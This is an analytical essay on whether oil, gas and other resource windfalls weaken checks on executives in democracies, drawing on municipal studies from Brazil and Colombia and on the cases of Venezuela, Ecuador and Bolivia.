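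A 2010 national survey appears to give more direct support. Respondents in low-tax municipalities with more royalties reported more offers of favours or goods for their votes. But the survey results also imply that an increase of half a standard deviation in royalties raised self-reported turnout by 36 percentage points, which is hard to believe when official records show an effect of 1.5 points from a change twice as large. The survey analysis covers only 885 people and deserves little weight.

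Voters might also re-elect mayors because services improve. Bhavnani and colleagues found no detectable rise in health or education spending where institutions were weak, which counts against this explanation. They found none where institutions were strong either, although their theory predicts that mayors there would spend the money on existing services.

### What does local tax collection measure?

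Bhavnani and colleagues treat a municipality's tax collection as a sign of horizontal accountability, meaning that courts, councils and auditors can check the mayor. But a town can collect taxes well and still have a council that does whatever the mayor wants. The researchers tested the link by comparing tax collection with the presence of citizen councils, which monitor policies such as education and policing. Towns that collected more tax were more likely to have these councils, though tax collection explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation. It explained 13 per cent of the variation in how well 304 municipalities complied with a transparency law.

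When they replaced taxes with the number of councils, royalties helped incumbents less where there were more councils, as the theory predicts. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, covers only the elections of 2008 and 2012, and relies on councils that may have been founded after the oil money arrived. When they used GDP per person instead of taxes, the difference between weak and strong municipalities was no longer statistically significant.

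Another problem is that Brazilian municipalities mainly tax urban property and services, so towns that collect a lot are likely to be urban and richer. The researchers allowed towns that differed in such characteristics to follow different trends over time, and the result hardly changed. But they did not let the effect of royalties vary with, for example, the rural share of the population, so the tax measure could be capturing a difference between urban and rural politics.

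The finding also fits the fiscal bargain. If residents who pay local taxes watch the mayor more closely, oil money would help incumbents least in high-tax towns, even if the courts and councils there were no better than elsewhere. Either explanation suggests that an established democracy has some protection as long as it keeps taxing its citizens. If it stopped, it would still be protected if institutions provide that protection, but would lose some of it if taxpayers do.

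### Corruption, challengers and missing services

Another Brazilian study, *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013), which has the same title as the cross-country study by Wiens and colleagues, found larger political effects from federal transfers. Like oil revenue, these transfers require little effort from mayors.

The federal government pays municipalities according to population brackets. A town that passes 10,189 inhabitants, for example, is entitled to more money than a nearly identical town just below the line. In municipalities with fewer than 50,000 people, these transfers supply about 40 per cent of revenue and local taxes only 6 per cent. Since 2003 the government has also audited municipalities chosen by public lottery, which gives a measure of corruption that does not depend on rumour or on whom the auditors suspect.

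In their 2012 manuscript, Brollo and colleagues report that transfers 10 per cent larger had these effects:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10% more transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found any irregularity | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Auditors found a severe irregularity | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayor won re-election, if running | 59% | +4 points |

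They argue that a bigger budget makes theft harder to notice. Suppose voters expect the mayor to take 10, but the mayor takes 15. With a budget of 100, the mayor spends 85 on services instead of 90, about 5.6 per cent less than voters expected. With a budget of 200, the mayor spends 185 instead of 190, a shortfall of 2.6 per cent. Voters cannot see the theft and judge the mayor's ability by the services they get, so the same theft lowers their opinion of the mayor less when the budget is larger.

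The larger budget also changes who runs for office. In the model, able people have more to lose if they are caught stealing, so the chance to steal attracts less able candidates more strongly. The mayor then faces weaker opponents and can steal more without losing re-election. This explains how corruption and re-election can rise together even though voters dislike corruption. The data support one of the model's predictions, that when an audit exposed corruption before an election, voters punished it less in towns just above a population threshold.

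Bhavnani and colleagues found that oil royalties changed neither the education nor the occupation of challengers, even in weak municipalities. Brollo and colleagues found that transfers had no effect on mayors' campaign money. Both groups found that windfalls help incumbents, but they disagree about how. The finding that incumbents gain is therefore more secure than either group's explanation for it.

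*Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Those with more oil had more revenue and reported spending more on public goods and services. But surveys and administrative records showed that public services, infrastructure, welfare payments and household income rose much less than the reported spending suggested, if they rose at all. An earlier version of the paper, using news reports and federal police data, found more allegations of illegal acts by mayors where oil output was very large. Allegations are weaker evidence than random audits, because journalists and police may look harder at towns with more money.

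Neither of these studies shows that tax money would have been spent better. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the use of tax and royalty revenue in 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. A national agency periodically reassesses local property values on a schedule that mayors can hardly influence, and each update raised property tax revenue by about 25 per cent. Martínez compared these increases with rises in royalties caused by changes in the world oil price.

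An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, about 4 US dollars, raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and improved an index of water quality by 14 per cent. The same amount in oil royalties had almost no effect on either, even though the law required municipalities to spend at least 75 per cent of royalties on education, health and water until they met set targets. They could spend most of the property tax as they liked. Property tax also improved services in towns that received oil money, so the difference is not simply that oil towns have worse governments.

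Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute mayors, find them guilty and remove them from office. Property tax appeared to make this less likely, but that estimate is not statistically significant. Protests about public services became more common with tax revenue and less common with royalties, but again Martínez could not rule out chance. So the evidence that municipal governments improve services more with property tax than with royalties is stronger than the evidence about why. Colombian mayors cannot stand for immediate re-election, which may make them less careful with royalties than mayors who can.

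Lucie Gadenne found a similar contrast in Brazil. According to Martínez, school infrastructure improved in municipalities that joined a programme to modernize tax collection, while larger transfers had no effect. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023), a study of 1,078 Colombian municipalities, found that resource-producing municipalities with more efficient administrations maintained more of their own tax collection. Good administration may therefore protect the link with taxpayers as well as the quality of spending.

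### American states, Alberta and Norwegian hydropower

Brazil and Colombia had weaker local governments than most established democracies, so evidence from richer countries is more relevant here, though there is less of it. In 2008 Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe published a study of American states over about seven decades, with case studies of Texas and Louisiana. They found that states more dependent on oil and coal had less competitive politics and slower growth.

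Texas and Louisiana were one-party states for much of that time, but so were Georgia and Mississippi, which had far less oil. Across the South, the Democratic Party kept its monopoly partly by preventing Black citizens from voting. Following the same states over time only partly solves this problem, because the South's politics and its oil industry both changed a great deal during the twentieth century.

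Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, is a well-known case of long one-party rule in a rich democracy. The Social Credit Party governed the province from 1935 to 1971. The Progressive Conservatives then won 12 elections in a row and governed until 2015. Alberta has no provincial sales tax, and in 2006 its government used an oil and gas surplus to send every resident 400 dollars. The Progressive Conservatives lost power in May 2015, less than a year after the oil price began to collapse and weeks after they had announced higher taxes.

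Oil money probably made it easier for Alberta's governments to stay popular, but it did not create the province's habit of keeping one party in power for decades. The dates fit rentier state theory badly. Social Credit had already governed for 12 years when the Leduc discovery of 1947 began the province's main oil boom, and it lost power two years before the price surge of 1973. The Progressive Conservatives then survived the price collapse of 1986. In Ontario, which has almost no oil, another Progressive Conservative party governed from 1943 to 1985. The electoral system also helped Alberta's governing party, which won 75 of 79 seats with 62 per cent of the vote in 1982.

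Norwegian municipalities show what windfalls do where local government is strong. Some of them earn a lot from hydropower, a resource rent that depends on rivers and steep terrain. According to Martínez, Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found in 2015 that this money made public spending less efficient, but by less than increases in other revenue did. The rentier theory predicts the opposite, that resource money does more damage than other money. An earlier Norwegian study, by Borge and Jørn Rattsø, found that property taxes made local services more efficient. The two results are compatible if efficiency depends on whether residents notice that they are paying, since they get a bill for property tax.

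### What a mayor cannot do

All these politicians held office under a higher government they did not control, so a mayor could hire supporters but could not cancel an election or replace the judges. Brazil's national electoral court oversees municipal elections, and federal auditors inspect the accounts. From 2013, the federal government required municipalities to spend new oil royalties on education and health, which is why Bhavnani and colleagues ended their study in 2012.

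Leaders of states and provinces have more power than mayors. In Louisiana, Governor Huey Long raised taxes on oil extraction in 1928 to pay for free schoolbooks, and by 1935 his allies in the legislature had given the state government control over local appointments and election officials. Poverty and one-party politics also made this possible, and Long never controlled the federal courts. Carlos Gervasoni found in 2010 that Argentine provinces that relied heavily on federal transfers were less democratic than others, though the country's national elections were competitive.

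Local studies therefore cannot measure the risk of democratic breakdown. They may understate the danger of executive aggrandizement, because a president who receives a windfall may also appoint the auditors, influence the choice of judges and control the state oil company. But they may also exaggerate the risk, because a small town often has no independent newspaper and only a weak opposition, while an established democracy usually has independent newspapers and a stronger opposition.

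## Why did Venezuelan democracy collapse?

Venezuela is the strongest evidence that resource wealth can ruin an established democracy. When Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, Venezuelans had chosen their governments in competitive elections for four decades. Less than twenty years later, they could no longer vote a government out. But oil was very cheap when Chávez won, and the democracy had already survived two large oil booms. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the booms or the busts did the damage, and about how much of it oil caused.

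### How oil money paid for the 1958 pact

Venezuela's first attempt at democracy lasted three years. The party Acción Democrática (AD) took power in 1945, organized workers and peasants into unions tied to the party, and demanded more money from the foreign oil companies. The companies, the church, rival parties and much of the business elite turned against it, and the army overthrew it in 1948. The dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez then enjoyed a much bigger oil boom. Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* reports that from 1950 to 1957 Venezuela accumulated more foreign exchange than any country except West Germany. He still fell in January 1958, after cutting subsidies to industry and losing the support of business, the church and his own officers.

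The party leaders who followed wanted above all to avoid another coup like the one in 1948. AD, COPEI (the Christian democratic party) and Unión Republicana Democrática signed the Pact of Punto Fijo in October 1958. They promised to respect the coming election and to share ministries, public jobs and contracts whoever won. In related agreements, they ruled out taking property without compensation, promised industry protection from imports, and promised workers collective bargaining and more social spending. AD's leader, Rómulo Betancourt, kept the Communist Party out of the pact.

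Oil money let the government give something to everyone. The provisional government paid bankers and industrialists about 1.4 billion dollars for debts left by the dictatorship, although most of the underlying contracts were illegal. It also paid for public works and wage subsidies to calm the poor. Social spending rose from 11 per cent of the budget under Pérez Jiménez to an average of 28 per cent between 1958 and 1973. Businesses paid the lowest taxes on the continent. The oil companies covered the difference, as the government raised its share of their profits from 52 per cent in 1957 to 78 per cent in 1970.

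This fits Dunning's theory that rents protect democracy by sparing the rich from taxation. But sparing the rich also left governments unable to tax. In 1966, AD tried to raise taxes to cover a shortfall in oil income, and the political crisis that followed discouraged later governments from trying again.

The new system put few limits on the president. A committee of 20 to 30 people chose all of AD's candidates for Congress, and the party expelled members who voted against it. Congress could therefore restrain a president only when the opposition controlled it. Congress passed about 28 laws a year between 1959 and 1982, compared with 300 in Argentina's lower house.

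### What two booms did to the budget

Between 1972 and 1975 the average price of Venezuelan oil rose from 2.10 to 10.90 dollars a barrel. By Karl's figures, state income rose from 21 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 38 per cent in 1974. Carlos Andrés Pérez of AD became president in 1974 with a majority in both houses of Congress. Congress gave him special powers to manage the economy.

The government planned to keep much of the money in an investment fund to avoid inflation, but it soon spent and borrowed instead. In 1974 it added 28 billion bolívares of credits to an initial budget of 14.5 billion, almost tripling planned spending, largely without scrutiny by Congress. State companies also ran up short-term debts that did not need Congress's approval. By the end of the decade, the country owed nearly twice as much as Congress had authorized.

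Venezuelans themselves contributed little to the state's tax revenue. Between 1977 and 1979 the state got 70 per cent of that revenue from company income tax, most of it from the oil industry. Personal income tax supplied 4 per cent. Domestic taxes on goods and services supplied 7 per cent, compared with 31 per cent across the Americas.

After the Iranian revolution pushed oil prices up again in 1979, the government again doubled its spending. Prices started to fall in 1983 and roughly halved in 1986. Venezuela's oil exports fell from $18.6 billion in 1981 to $7.2 billion in 1986, when the government spent $18.1 billion on day-to-day costs and debt payments. Presidents from both main parties covered the gap by borrowing, and official long-term foreign debt rose from $8.6 billion in 1978 to almost $33 billion in 1986. In 1982 the government also took over the reserve fund of the state oil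 company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), which had until then been largely free of political interference.

Raising taxes was the obvious alternative. But President Jaime Lusinchi remarked that "in Venezuela only the stupid pay taxes", and the state had few officials who knew how to collect them. Karl adds that politicians feared taxpayers might demand to know where the oil money had gone. This is the fiscal bargain from the government's side, and it suggests that low taxes protected politicians from questions even in a country with free elections.

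### From the riots of 1989 to the election of Chávez

Pérez won a second term in December 1988, largely because voters associated him with the prosperity of the 1970s. By then average real income had barely returned to its 1973 level, and ten times as many households lived in poverty as in 1981. In February 1989, almost without warning, Pérez announced an austerity programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund. It ended most price controls, doubled the price of petrol and raised transport fares by 30 per cent. Riots spread through Caracas and other cities, and soldiers killed hundreds of people.

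In 1992 Hugo Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, led a failed coup. Other officers tried again that November. The timing of these attempts doesn't match the economy well, since GDP had grown by almost 10 per cent in 1991. But many Venezuelans benefited little from that growth, and Chávez became popular after a short television appearance in which he accepted responsibility for the failure.

The two main parties, AD and COPEI, kept their voters for a surprisingly long time. Their candidates together won 85 per cent of the presidential vote in 1973 and 93 per cent in 1988, after five years of falling oil prices. In 1993 they won about 46 per cent. COPEI's founder, Rafael Caldera, left the party and won that election as an independent, and a banking crisis then used up much of his government's money. By 1998 Venezuelan oil was selling for about 11 dollars a barrel. Days before that year's vote,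 AD and COPEI dropped their own candidates to back another opponent of Chávez, but they contributed only about 11 per cent of the total vote. Chávez won with 56 per cent.

### Was Venezuela still an established democracy in 1998?

In some ways Venezuelan democracy was stronger than its reputation. Both coup attempts in 1992 had failed. Courts and legislators removed President Pérez legally in 1993, when the Supreme Court cleared the way for his trial over a secret fund and the Senate suspended him from office. Voters had elected state governors directly since 1989. When the old parties lost the 1998 presidential election to Hugo Chávez, who had led the first coup attempt, they handed over power.

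Venezuela's institutions had little support outside the parties that ran them. Party leaders influenced the choice of judges, and Congress had let presidents spend most of the oil money without its approval. In a survey from the early 1970s, before any bust, 81 per cent of Venezuelans agreed that politicians always lied. *Recent Venezuelan Political Studies*, a review of books on the subject, argues that disillusionment had been building for decades before the riots of 1989 made it visible.

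Venezuela in 1998 therefore easily met the electoral half of the definition but only partly met the other half. Its limits on the executive depended on competition between two parties. Once those parties collapsed, few people were willing to defend a Congress and a Supreme Court that they saw as belonging to the parties.

### How Chávez removed the limits

Chávez had promised a new constitution and began work on it at once. The existing constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on calling one. Chávez's allies won more than nine tenths of the assembly's seats with a much smaller share of the vote. The assembly gave itself power over the judges, stripped Congress of most of its functions and then dissolved it. In December 1999 voters approved a constitution that lengthened the president's term from five years to six, allowed immediate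 re-election and abolished the Senate. Oil was still cheap that year, averaging about 16 dollars a barrel, so the oil boom cannot explain these changes.

The struggle over PDVSA came next. The company had nominally belonged to the state since 1976, but its managers kept considerable independence and a growing share of its income. In 2001 Chávez decreed a law that raised royalties on most oil to 30 per cent, so the government collected more money regardless of the company's costs. In early 2002 he replaced the board and dismissed senior managers on television. Mass protests led to a coup in April. Its leader, the businessman Pedro Carmona, dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court, but loyal soldiers and crowds of supporters restored Chávez within two days.

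In December 2002 PDVSA's managers and many of its workers joined a strike intended to force Chávez out. Oil output collapsed, and GDP in the first quarter of 2003 was about a quarter lower than a year earlier. Chávez outlasted the strike and dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce. Caselli and Tesei's model of windfalls assumes that the incumbent controls all the rents, which was nearly true in Venezuela after the strike.

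The opposition then tried to remove Chávez through a recall referendum, which the new constitution allowed. Chávez later told supporters that a pollster had warned him in 2003 that he would lose an immediate vote, and that he had responded by launching the "missions", programmes for health care, literacy and cheap food. PDVSA paid for much of the missions directly as oil prices rose. The electoral authorities rejected one petition and disputed signatures on another, which delayed the vote until August 2004. Chávez won it with 59 per cent.

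Three months before the 2004 recall referendum, Chávez's majority in the National Assembly raised the number of Supreme Court judges from 20 to 32, and in December it filled the new seats with supporters. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, leaving Chávez's allies with every seat. The government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of a leading opposition television channel in 2007, ended term limits by referendum in 2009, and that year jailed a judge for releasing a banker whom Chávez wanted in prison.

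Much of the oil money bypassed the budget. In 2005 the government created a development fund, Fonden, which received PDVSA payments and some of the central bank's reserves and spent them as the president decided. It took in roughly 100 billion dollars in its first seven years. The government also based its budgets on unrealistically low oil prices. The 2008 budget assumed 35 dollars a barrel, but the average was about 87, so the budget that the Assembly approved left out about 60 per cent of the price of each barrel. Pérez had used additional appropriations in much the same way in 1974, but Congress still had a real opposition then, and voters removed his party from office in 1978.

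Official figures show that the poverty rate roughly halved between 2003 and 2008, which gave many people good reason to vote for Chávez. Opponents could still win some elections, but the elections were increasingly unfair because the government controlled most broadcasters and used state money and public workers in its campaigns.

### How Maduro kept power without a boom

Chávez died in March 2013, and Nicolás Maduro won the election to succeed him by about 1.5 percentage points. The price of oil fell from about 100 dollars a barrel in mid-2014 to an average of about 35 in 2016. In December 2015 the opposition won two thirds of the National Assembly. The outgoing Assembly quickly appointed new Supreme Court judges, and the court voided almost every law the new Assembly passed. In 2016 the electoral authorities stopped a campaign for a recall vote against Maduro. In 2017 Maduro created a constituent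 assembly made up entirely of his supporters, which took over the legislature's powers.

The economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021. The United States restricted the government's borrowing in 2017 and its oil sales in 2019, which deepened the contraction, but the court had disabled the Assembly before either measure. In July 2024 the electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing results from each polling station. The opposition collected and published tally sheets showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won about two thirds of the vote.

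### Who governs Venezuela in late 2026?

The US operation that removed Maduro in January left his government largely in place, with his former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president. According to La Prensa's *La ruta de Estados Unidos para Venezuela* (2026), a US plan from late October calls for reform of the courts and the electoral system, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant and the country would vote. The Rio Times' *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027* (2026) reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, hopes for elections in 2027 but has not guaranteed them.

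María Corina Machado, the main opposition leader, returned to Venezuela in October. The authorities still bar her from standing for election, according to MercoPress' *Machado unveils her government programme for Venezuela* (2026). In *Las dos incógnitas que desvelan a Venezuela*, written from Caracas in early December, Jacquelin (2026) reported that the government had freed almost two thirds of its political prisoners but still held more than 350. He found that US officials had put more effort into oil deals than into the move to democracy.

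Control of the oil money has partly moved abroad. A US-controlled account received 12.26 billion dollars from Venezuelan oil, according to a confidential audit described in The Rio Times' *US Account Took In US$12.26B Venezuelan Oil* (2026). The US State Department says it returned 98.7 per cent, and most of the money went to supply Venezuelan banks with dollars, according to 14ymedio's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026). In August the campaign group Transparencia Venezuela complained that the fund was opaque and asked PDVSA to account for its exports, as Infobae's *Exigen a Delcy Rodríguez precisar cuánto recibió* (2026) reported. Venezuela's government therefore depends on Washington to get its income, and Venezuelan voters still have no control over the government or the income.

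### Was it the boom or the bust?

Karl argues that a country that builds its state on oil payments from foreign companies never develops the ability to tax. Business, unions and parties organize to get a share of the payments, and their demands grow during a boom. When prices fall, the government cannot raise taxes and is afraid to cut anyone's share, so it borrows until lenders refuse. The cuts then come suddenly and do more harm than earlier ones would have. Karl's best evidence is that three presidents from two rival parties behaved in much the same way between 1974 and 1988. She also says the outcome was not inevitable, because the founders of the democracy could have built a professional civil service or reformed taxes.

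Dunning agrees that oil paid for the 1958 settlement but sees this as a benefit that Venezuela lost when the money ran short. Both accounts predict trouble in the 1980s, so the timing of the parties' fall does not show which is right. They disagree about what Venezuela would have been like without oil. Costa Rica, which had no oil, remained a democracy through a severe debt crisis in the early 1980s, which favours Karl's view that oil made Venezuela less able to adjust. But Costa Rica had also abolished its army in 1948, and most other Latin American democracies of the 1950s and 1960s fell to coups that Venezuela avoided.

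Another explanation focuses on the parties, which had excluded the left, ignored workers outside the unions (more than half the labour force) and stopped offering voters a real choice. Such decay can endanger democracy even without large oil rents. In Peru, the parties collapsed at the end of the 1980s, voters chose the outsider Alberto Fujimori in 1990, and he closed Congress two years later. But this explanation overlaps with Karl's, because oil money had helped Venezuela's parties become so closed.

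Machado offers the simplest explanation, that the country's rulers chose its decline. "It was not for lack of resources: it was intentional," she told investors in November, according to MercoPress. Chávez's choices clearly mattered in 1999, when he replaced the constitution while he had little oil money to spend. Another president elected in the same conditions might have tried to work with Congress, as Caldera had.

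The table compares the oil price with the main political events.

| Years | Oil price, dollars a barrel (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1975 | 11 | Congress gives Pérez special economic powers; elections stay fair |
| 1993–1998 | 11 to 18 | The two main parties collapse |
| 1999 | 16 | A constituent assembly dissolves Congress |
| 2004–2008 | 33, rising to 87 | Chávez wins the recall vote, packs the Supreme Court and closes off opposition media |
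| 2015–2017 | 35 to 47 | The Supreme Court and a constituent assembly disable the legislature |

Low oil prices explain the fall of the old parties better than high prices do. The biggest single break with checks on the presidency came in 1999, before the boom, so the usual claim that Chávez dismantled them fastest when prices were high is only partly right. The boom mattered most in 2003 and 2004, when Chávez faced a recall vote that he expected to lose and had the oil company and rising prices to help him win it. Without them, voters might well have ended his presidency after less than six years, while many of the limits on the office could still be restored.

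Ordinary Venezuelans paid more tax while Chávez was removing limits on his power than they had in the 1970s, because Venezuela introduced VAT in 1993 and his government ran a campaign against tax evasion from 2003. This does not support the idea that citizens stopped monitoring the government because they were untaxed. Millions also marched, went on strike and signed petitions against Chávez. They lost because he controlled the oil money and, increasingly, the institutions that judged their complaints.

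In the elections of 1998 and 2015, voters punished the governing parties after the oil price fell. The losers left office in 1998, but in 2015 a Supreme Court that allies of Chávez and Maduro had filled took away the winners' power, although the government had far less money than a few years earlier.

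## Did the commodity boom help presidents in Ecuador and Bolivia concentrate power?

Rafael Correa, president of Ecuador from 2007 to 2017, and Evo Morales, president of Bolivia from 2006 to 2019, governed during the same price boom as Chávez. Like him, each brought in a new constitution, gained influence over the judges and tried to remove the limit on presidential terms. The boom probably did more to keep both men popular than to help them come to power, because parties and courts in both countries were already failing before prices rose. Both men's parties have since lost the presidency.

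### How each state raised its share

Oil averaged about 29 dollars a barrel in 2003 and more than 100 from 2011 to 2013, and the boom ended when the price fell in 2014. Bolivia mainly exports gas, but its contracts with Brazil and Argentina linked the gas price to the price of oil products, so its income followed oil prices with a delay of a few months.

Companies in Bolivia's newer gas fields paid a royalty of 18 per cent until May 2005, when Congress added a direct tax of 32 per cent, raising the state's share to 50 per cent. On 1 May 2006 Morales announced a nationalization and sent soldiers to the gas fields. In *Recursos Naturales, Populismo Rentista y Tentaciones Hegemónicas en América del Sur*, Mazzuca (2012) calls the occupation purely symbolic and writes that the state's share rose to 82 per cent. That rate applied only to the two largest fields, and only until the companies signed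 new contracts in October 2006.

In Ecuador, a law of April 2006 made oil companies give the state at least half of the extra revenue they earned when the oil price rose above its level at the time they signed their contracts. Correa raised this share to 99 per cent by decree in October 2007. A company that had signed when oil cost 25 dollars a barrel and sold it for 70 owed at least 22.50 dollars a barrel under the law and 44.55 under the decree. From 2010 the government replaced these contracts with ones that paid companies a flat fee, often about 35 dollars a barrel, and kept the rest. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, left. The state now took the full gain or loss when prices changed, and in early 2016 Ecuador's oil sold for less than the fee.

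These rounded figures show the change in government income.

| | Before | Near the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia: oil and gas revenue | $0.7 billion (2005) | $5 billion (2013) |
| Bolivia: all revenue, share of GDP | 25% (2004) | 40% (2014) |
| Ecuador: oil revenue | $3 billion (2006) | $13 billion (2011) |
| Ecuador: all revenue, share of GDP | 25% (2006) | 39% (2011) |

Ecuador's tax service collected about 10 per cent of GDP in 2006 and about 13 per cent in 2014, so oil money did not replace ordinary taxes. If the boom weakened checks on Correa, it did not do so by replacing those taxes.

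### What Correa and Morales did to the limits on their power

Correa took office in January 2007 with no allies in Congress, because his movement had run no congressional candidates. He called a referendum on a constituent assembly. When legislators tried to stop it, the electoral tribunal dismissed 57 of the 100 members, and their substitutes took the seats. Voters approved the assembly in April with 82 per cent of the vote. Later that month the Constitutional Tribunal ordered most of the 57 reinstated, and Congress, with the substitutes seated, responded by dismissing the tribunal's judges. Correa's movement won 80 of the assembly's 130 seats, and the assembly suspended Congress in November.

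The constitution that Ecuadorians approved in September 2008 strengthened the president and allowed one re-election, and Correa won again in 2009. In May 2011 he narrowly won a referendum that let a three-member council, including his nominee, reorganize the courts. That year, a court sentenced three directors and a columnist of the newspaper *El Universo* to prison for libelling Correa, who later pardoned them. A media law of June 2013 created a regulator with power to fine news outlets and made "media lynching" an offence. In December 2015 his majority in the National Assembly abolished term limits without a referendum, though the change did not allow him to run in 2017.

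Morales moved more slowly because his party, the Movement for Socialism (MAS), lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constituent assembly. The assembly approved a draft in late 2007 with most of the opposition absent, during riots in which three people died. Congress then renegotiated more than 100 articles, and Morales promised to seek only one more term. Voters approved the constitution in January 2009.

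By then, resignations and impeachments had left the Constitutional Tribunal unable to sit. A law of February 2010 let Morales appoint interim judges. From 2011 Bolivians elected their top judges, but a legislature in which MAS held two thirds of the seats chose the candidates. More than half of the voters cast blank or spoiled ballots. Prosecutors also pursued elected opponents, including the mayors of Sucre and Potosí, on what Mazzuca calls flimsy legal pretexts. Morales used media rules less than Correa did, though a 2011 law reserved a third of broadcasting frequencies for the state.

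In 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Morales's first term did not count toward the term limit because the new constitution had refounded the state. He won a third term in 2014. In a referendum on 21 February 2016, 51 per cent of voters voted against letting him run for a fourth. In November 2017 the tribunal allowed it anyway, ruling that term limits violated his human rights.

Morales needed a ten-point lead to win the October 2019 election without a runoff. Officials stopped publishing the quick count when about 84 per cent of the votes were in and he led by about eight points. When they resumed a day later, his lead was just over ten. Auditors from the Organization of American States reported manipulation, including forged tally sheets and undisclosed computer servers. Other researchers later showed that the late shift towards Morales could have come from the order in which areas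 reported, which weakens the statistical case for fraud but does not explain the forged sheets. After weeks of protest and a police mutiny, the head of the armed forces suggested that Morales resign, and he did so on 10 November, in what his supporters call a coup.

### The case for "rentier populism"

Mazzuca argues that the boom made these presidencies durable. He uses "rentier populism" to describe an alliance between a government that controls resource income and the informal sector, people who work without contracts or social insurance. The government pays them cash transfers in return for votes and crowds.

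According to Mazzuca, Bolivia paid transfers of 29 dollars a year to each primary pupil in state schools and 340 dollars to each person over 60. With roughly 1.8 million pupils and 750,000 older people, the transfers cost about 300 million dollars a year, less than a fifth of the 1.6 billion that Bolivia raised from hydrocarbon taxes in 2008.

A rentier populist government can ignore the investors who most want independent courts and legislatures because it does not need their money. Mazzuca also thinks that repeated victories embolden a president to treat any judge or legislator who objects as an enemy of the majority. By his count, Ecuador held five votes that were in effect referendums on Correa, about one a year, and Bolivia held three on Morales, each with support of about 65 per cent. So voters judged the president more often, while courts, auditors and legislators did so less.

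Borrowing can bring outside scrutiny too. A senior Argentine official told Mazzuca that the International Monetary Fund had at least audited the books occasionally under an earlier president.

The political scientist Kurt Weyland applied rentier theory to the region in 2009. He argued that windfalls made economic restraint look unnecessary, which favoured radical outsiders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, while left-wing governments without such windfalls stayed moderate. *Explaining the Rise of the Left in Latin America* similarly predicts that price booms loosen the economic limits on governments. These arguments are about who wins and what they spend, and bear only indirectly on checks on the executive. In *Resource rents and populism in resource-dependent economies*, Seghezza and Pittaluga (2018) associate populist spending in the three countries with rents over the price cycle, and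 note that this spending coincided with weaker democratic institutions.

*Explaining the Oil Advantage* (Mahdavi 2015) examines five parliamentary elections in Iran between 1992 and 2008. Members from districts with more resource revenue won re-election more often, but there was little sign of this advantage in districts that elected several members. One explanation is that voters can credit a single member for a new road more easily than they can credit a group. A president also holds office alone, so the finding suggests that Correa and Morales could turn spending into votes. But Iran's authorities decide who may run, so the size of the effect there is a poor guide to Latin America.

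### Did the presidents need the money to break the institutions?

Mazzuca also argues that a rentier coalition attacks legislatures and courts while it is forming, because they stand between it and the resource income. The dates do not support this well. Bolivia's Congress passed the 2005 law against the wishes of the president, Carlos Mesa, who resigned weeks later. Ecuador's 2006 law came under Alfredo Palacio, a caretaker president with no party. Mazzuca credits that law to Correa as Palacio's economy minister, but Correa had left the post in August 2005. So both states raised their share through ordinary legislation under weak presidents.

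Correa attacked Congress in March 2007, seven months before his 99 per cent decree. As with Chávez in 1999, the biggest break came at the start, when the president was popular but had spent little resource money.

The institutions he attacked were already weak. None of the three presidents whom Ecuadorians elected between 1996 and 2002 finished his term. In December 2004 Congress replaced 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges in one session, and the country then went most of 2005 without a Supreme Court. In Bolivia, the three main parties together won almost three quarters of the vote in 1989 and about 42 per cent in 2002. Protests over gas exports forced President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada out in 2003, and by 2005 only one of the three parties ran a presidential candidate, who got about 6 per cent. Mazzuca accepts that party collapse explains where such presidents came from, and claims only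 that the boom explains why they lasted.

The claim that the boom helped presidents govern has better support. After a decade in which presidents kept falling, Correa and Morales restored the authority of the office, and Mazzuca describes the boom as a blessing for the ability to govern. Bolivia also fits Dunning's argument that rents stabilize democracy, because gas income let Morales help the poor without taking much from the rich. In the 2008 compromise, he agreed that a new limit on the size of estates would not apply to land people already owned, and the eastern landowners' resistance faded. Morales was more secure in office than his predecessors, but the checks on his power grew weaker.

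Presidents copying Chávez's constitutional strategy, which doesn't require oil, may explain part of the pattern. Weyland (2013) argues that Chávez's success encouraged presidents such as Morales, who wanted to end instability and secure their own supremacy, to follow his example. Chávez, Morales and Correa all called constituent assemblies within months of taking office, as Mazzuca also notes.

### Other exporters in the same boom

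Chile, Peru, Colombia and Brazil also sold their minerals, oil or crops at record prices, and none of their presidents gained comparable power.

| Country | Who received most of the rent | Parties before the boom | What happened to presidential terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | The state | Collapsing | Legislature abolished limits in 2015 |
| Bolivia | The state | Collapsing | Court lifted limits in 2017 |
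| Chile | The state, from its own copper mines and taxes | Stable | No change |
| Peru | Private mining companies, which paid tax | Collapsed | No change |
| Colombia | Shared between the state and companies | Weakening | Court blocked a third term in 2010 |
| Brazil | Mostly private | Stable | No change |

Chile is the most useful comparison, because Mazzuca ranks it as more dependent on resource revenue than Ecuador. A budget rule tied spending to an expert forecast of the long-run copper price, so the government had to save much of the windfall, and its main stabilization fund held about 20 billion dollars at the end of 2008. President Michelle Bachelet left office in 2010 with approval of around 80 per cent. The constitution barred her from running again immediately, and she handed power to an opponent. Chile's government also owned its copper mines before the boom, so it avoided the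 fights over ownership that Mazzuca thinks deepened the divisions elsewhere.

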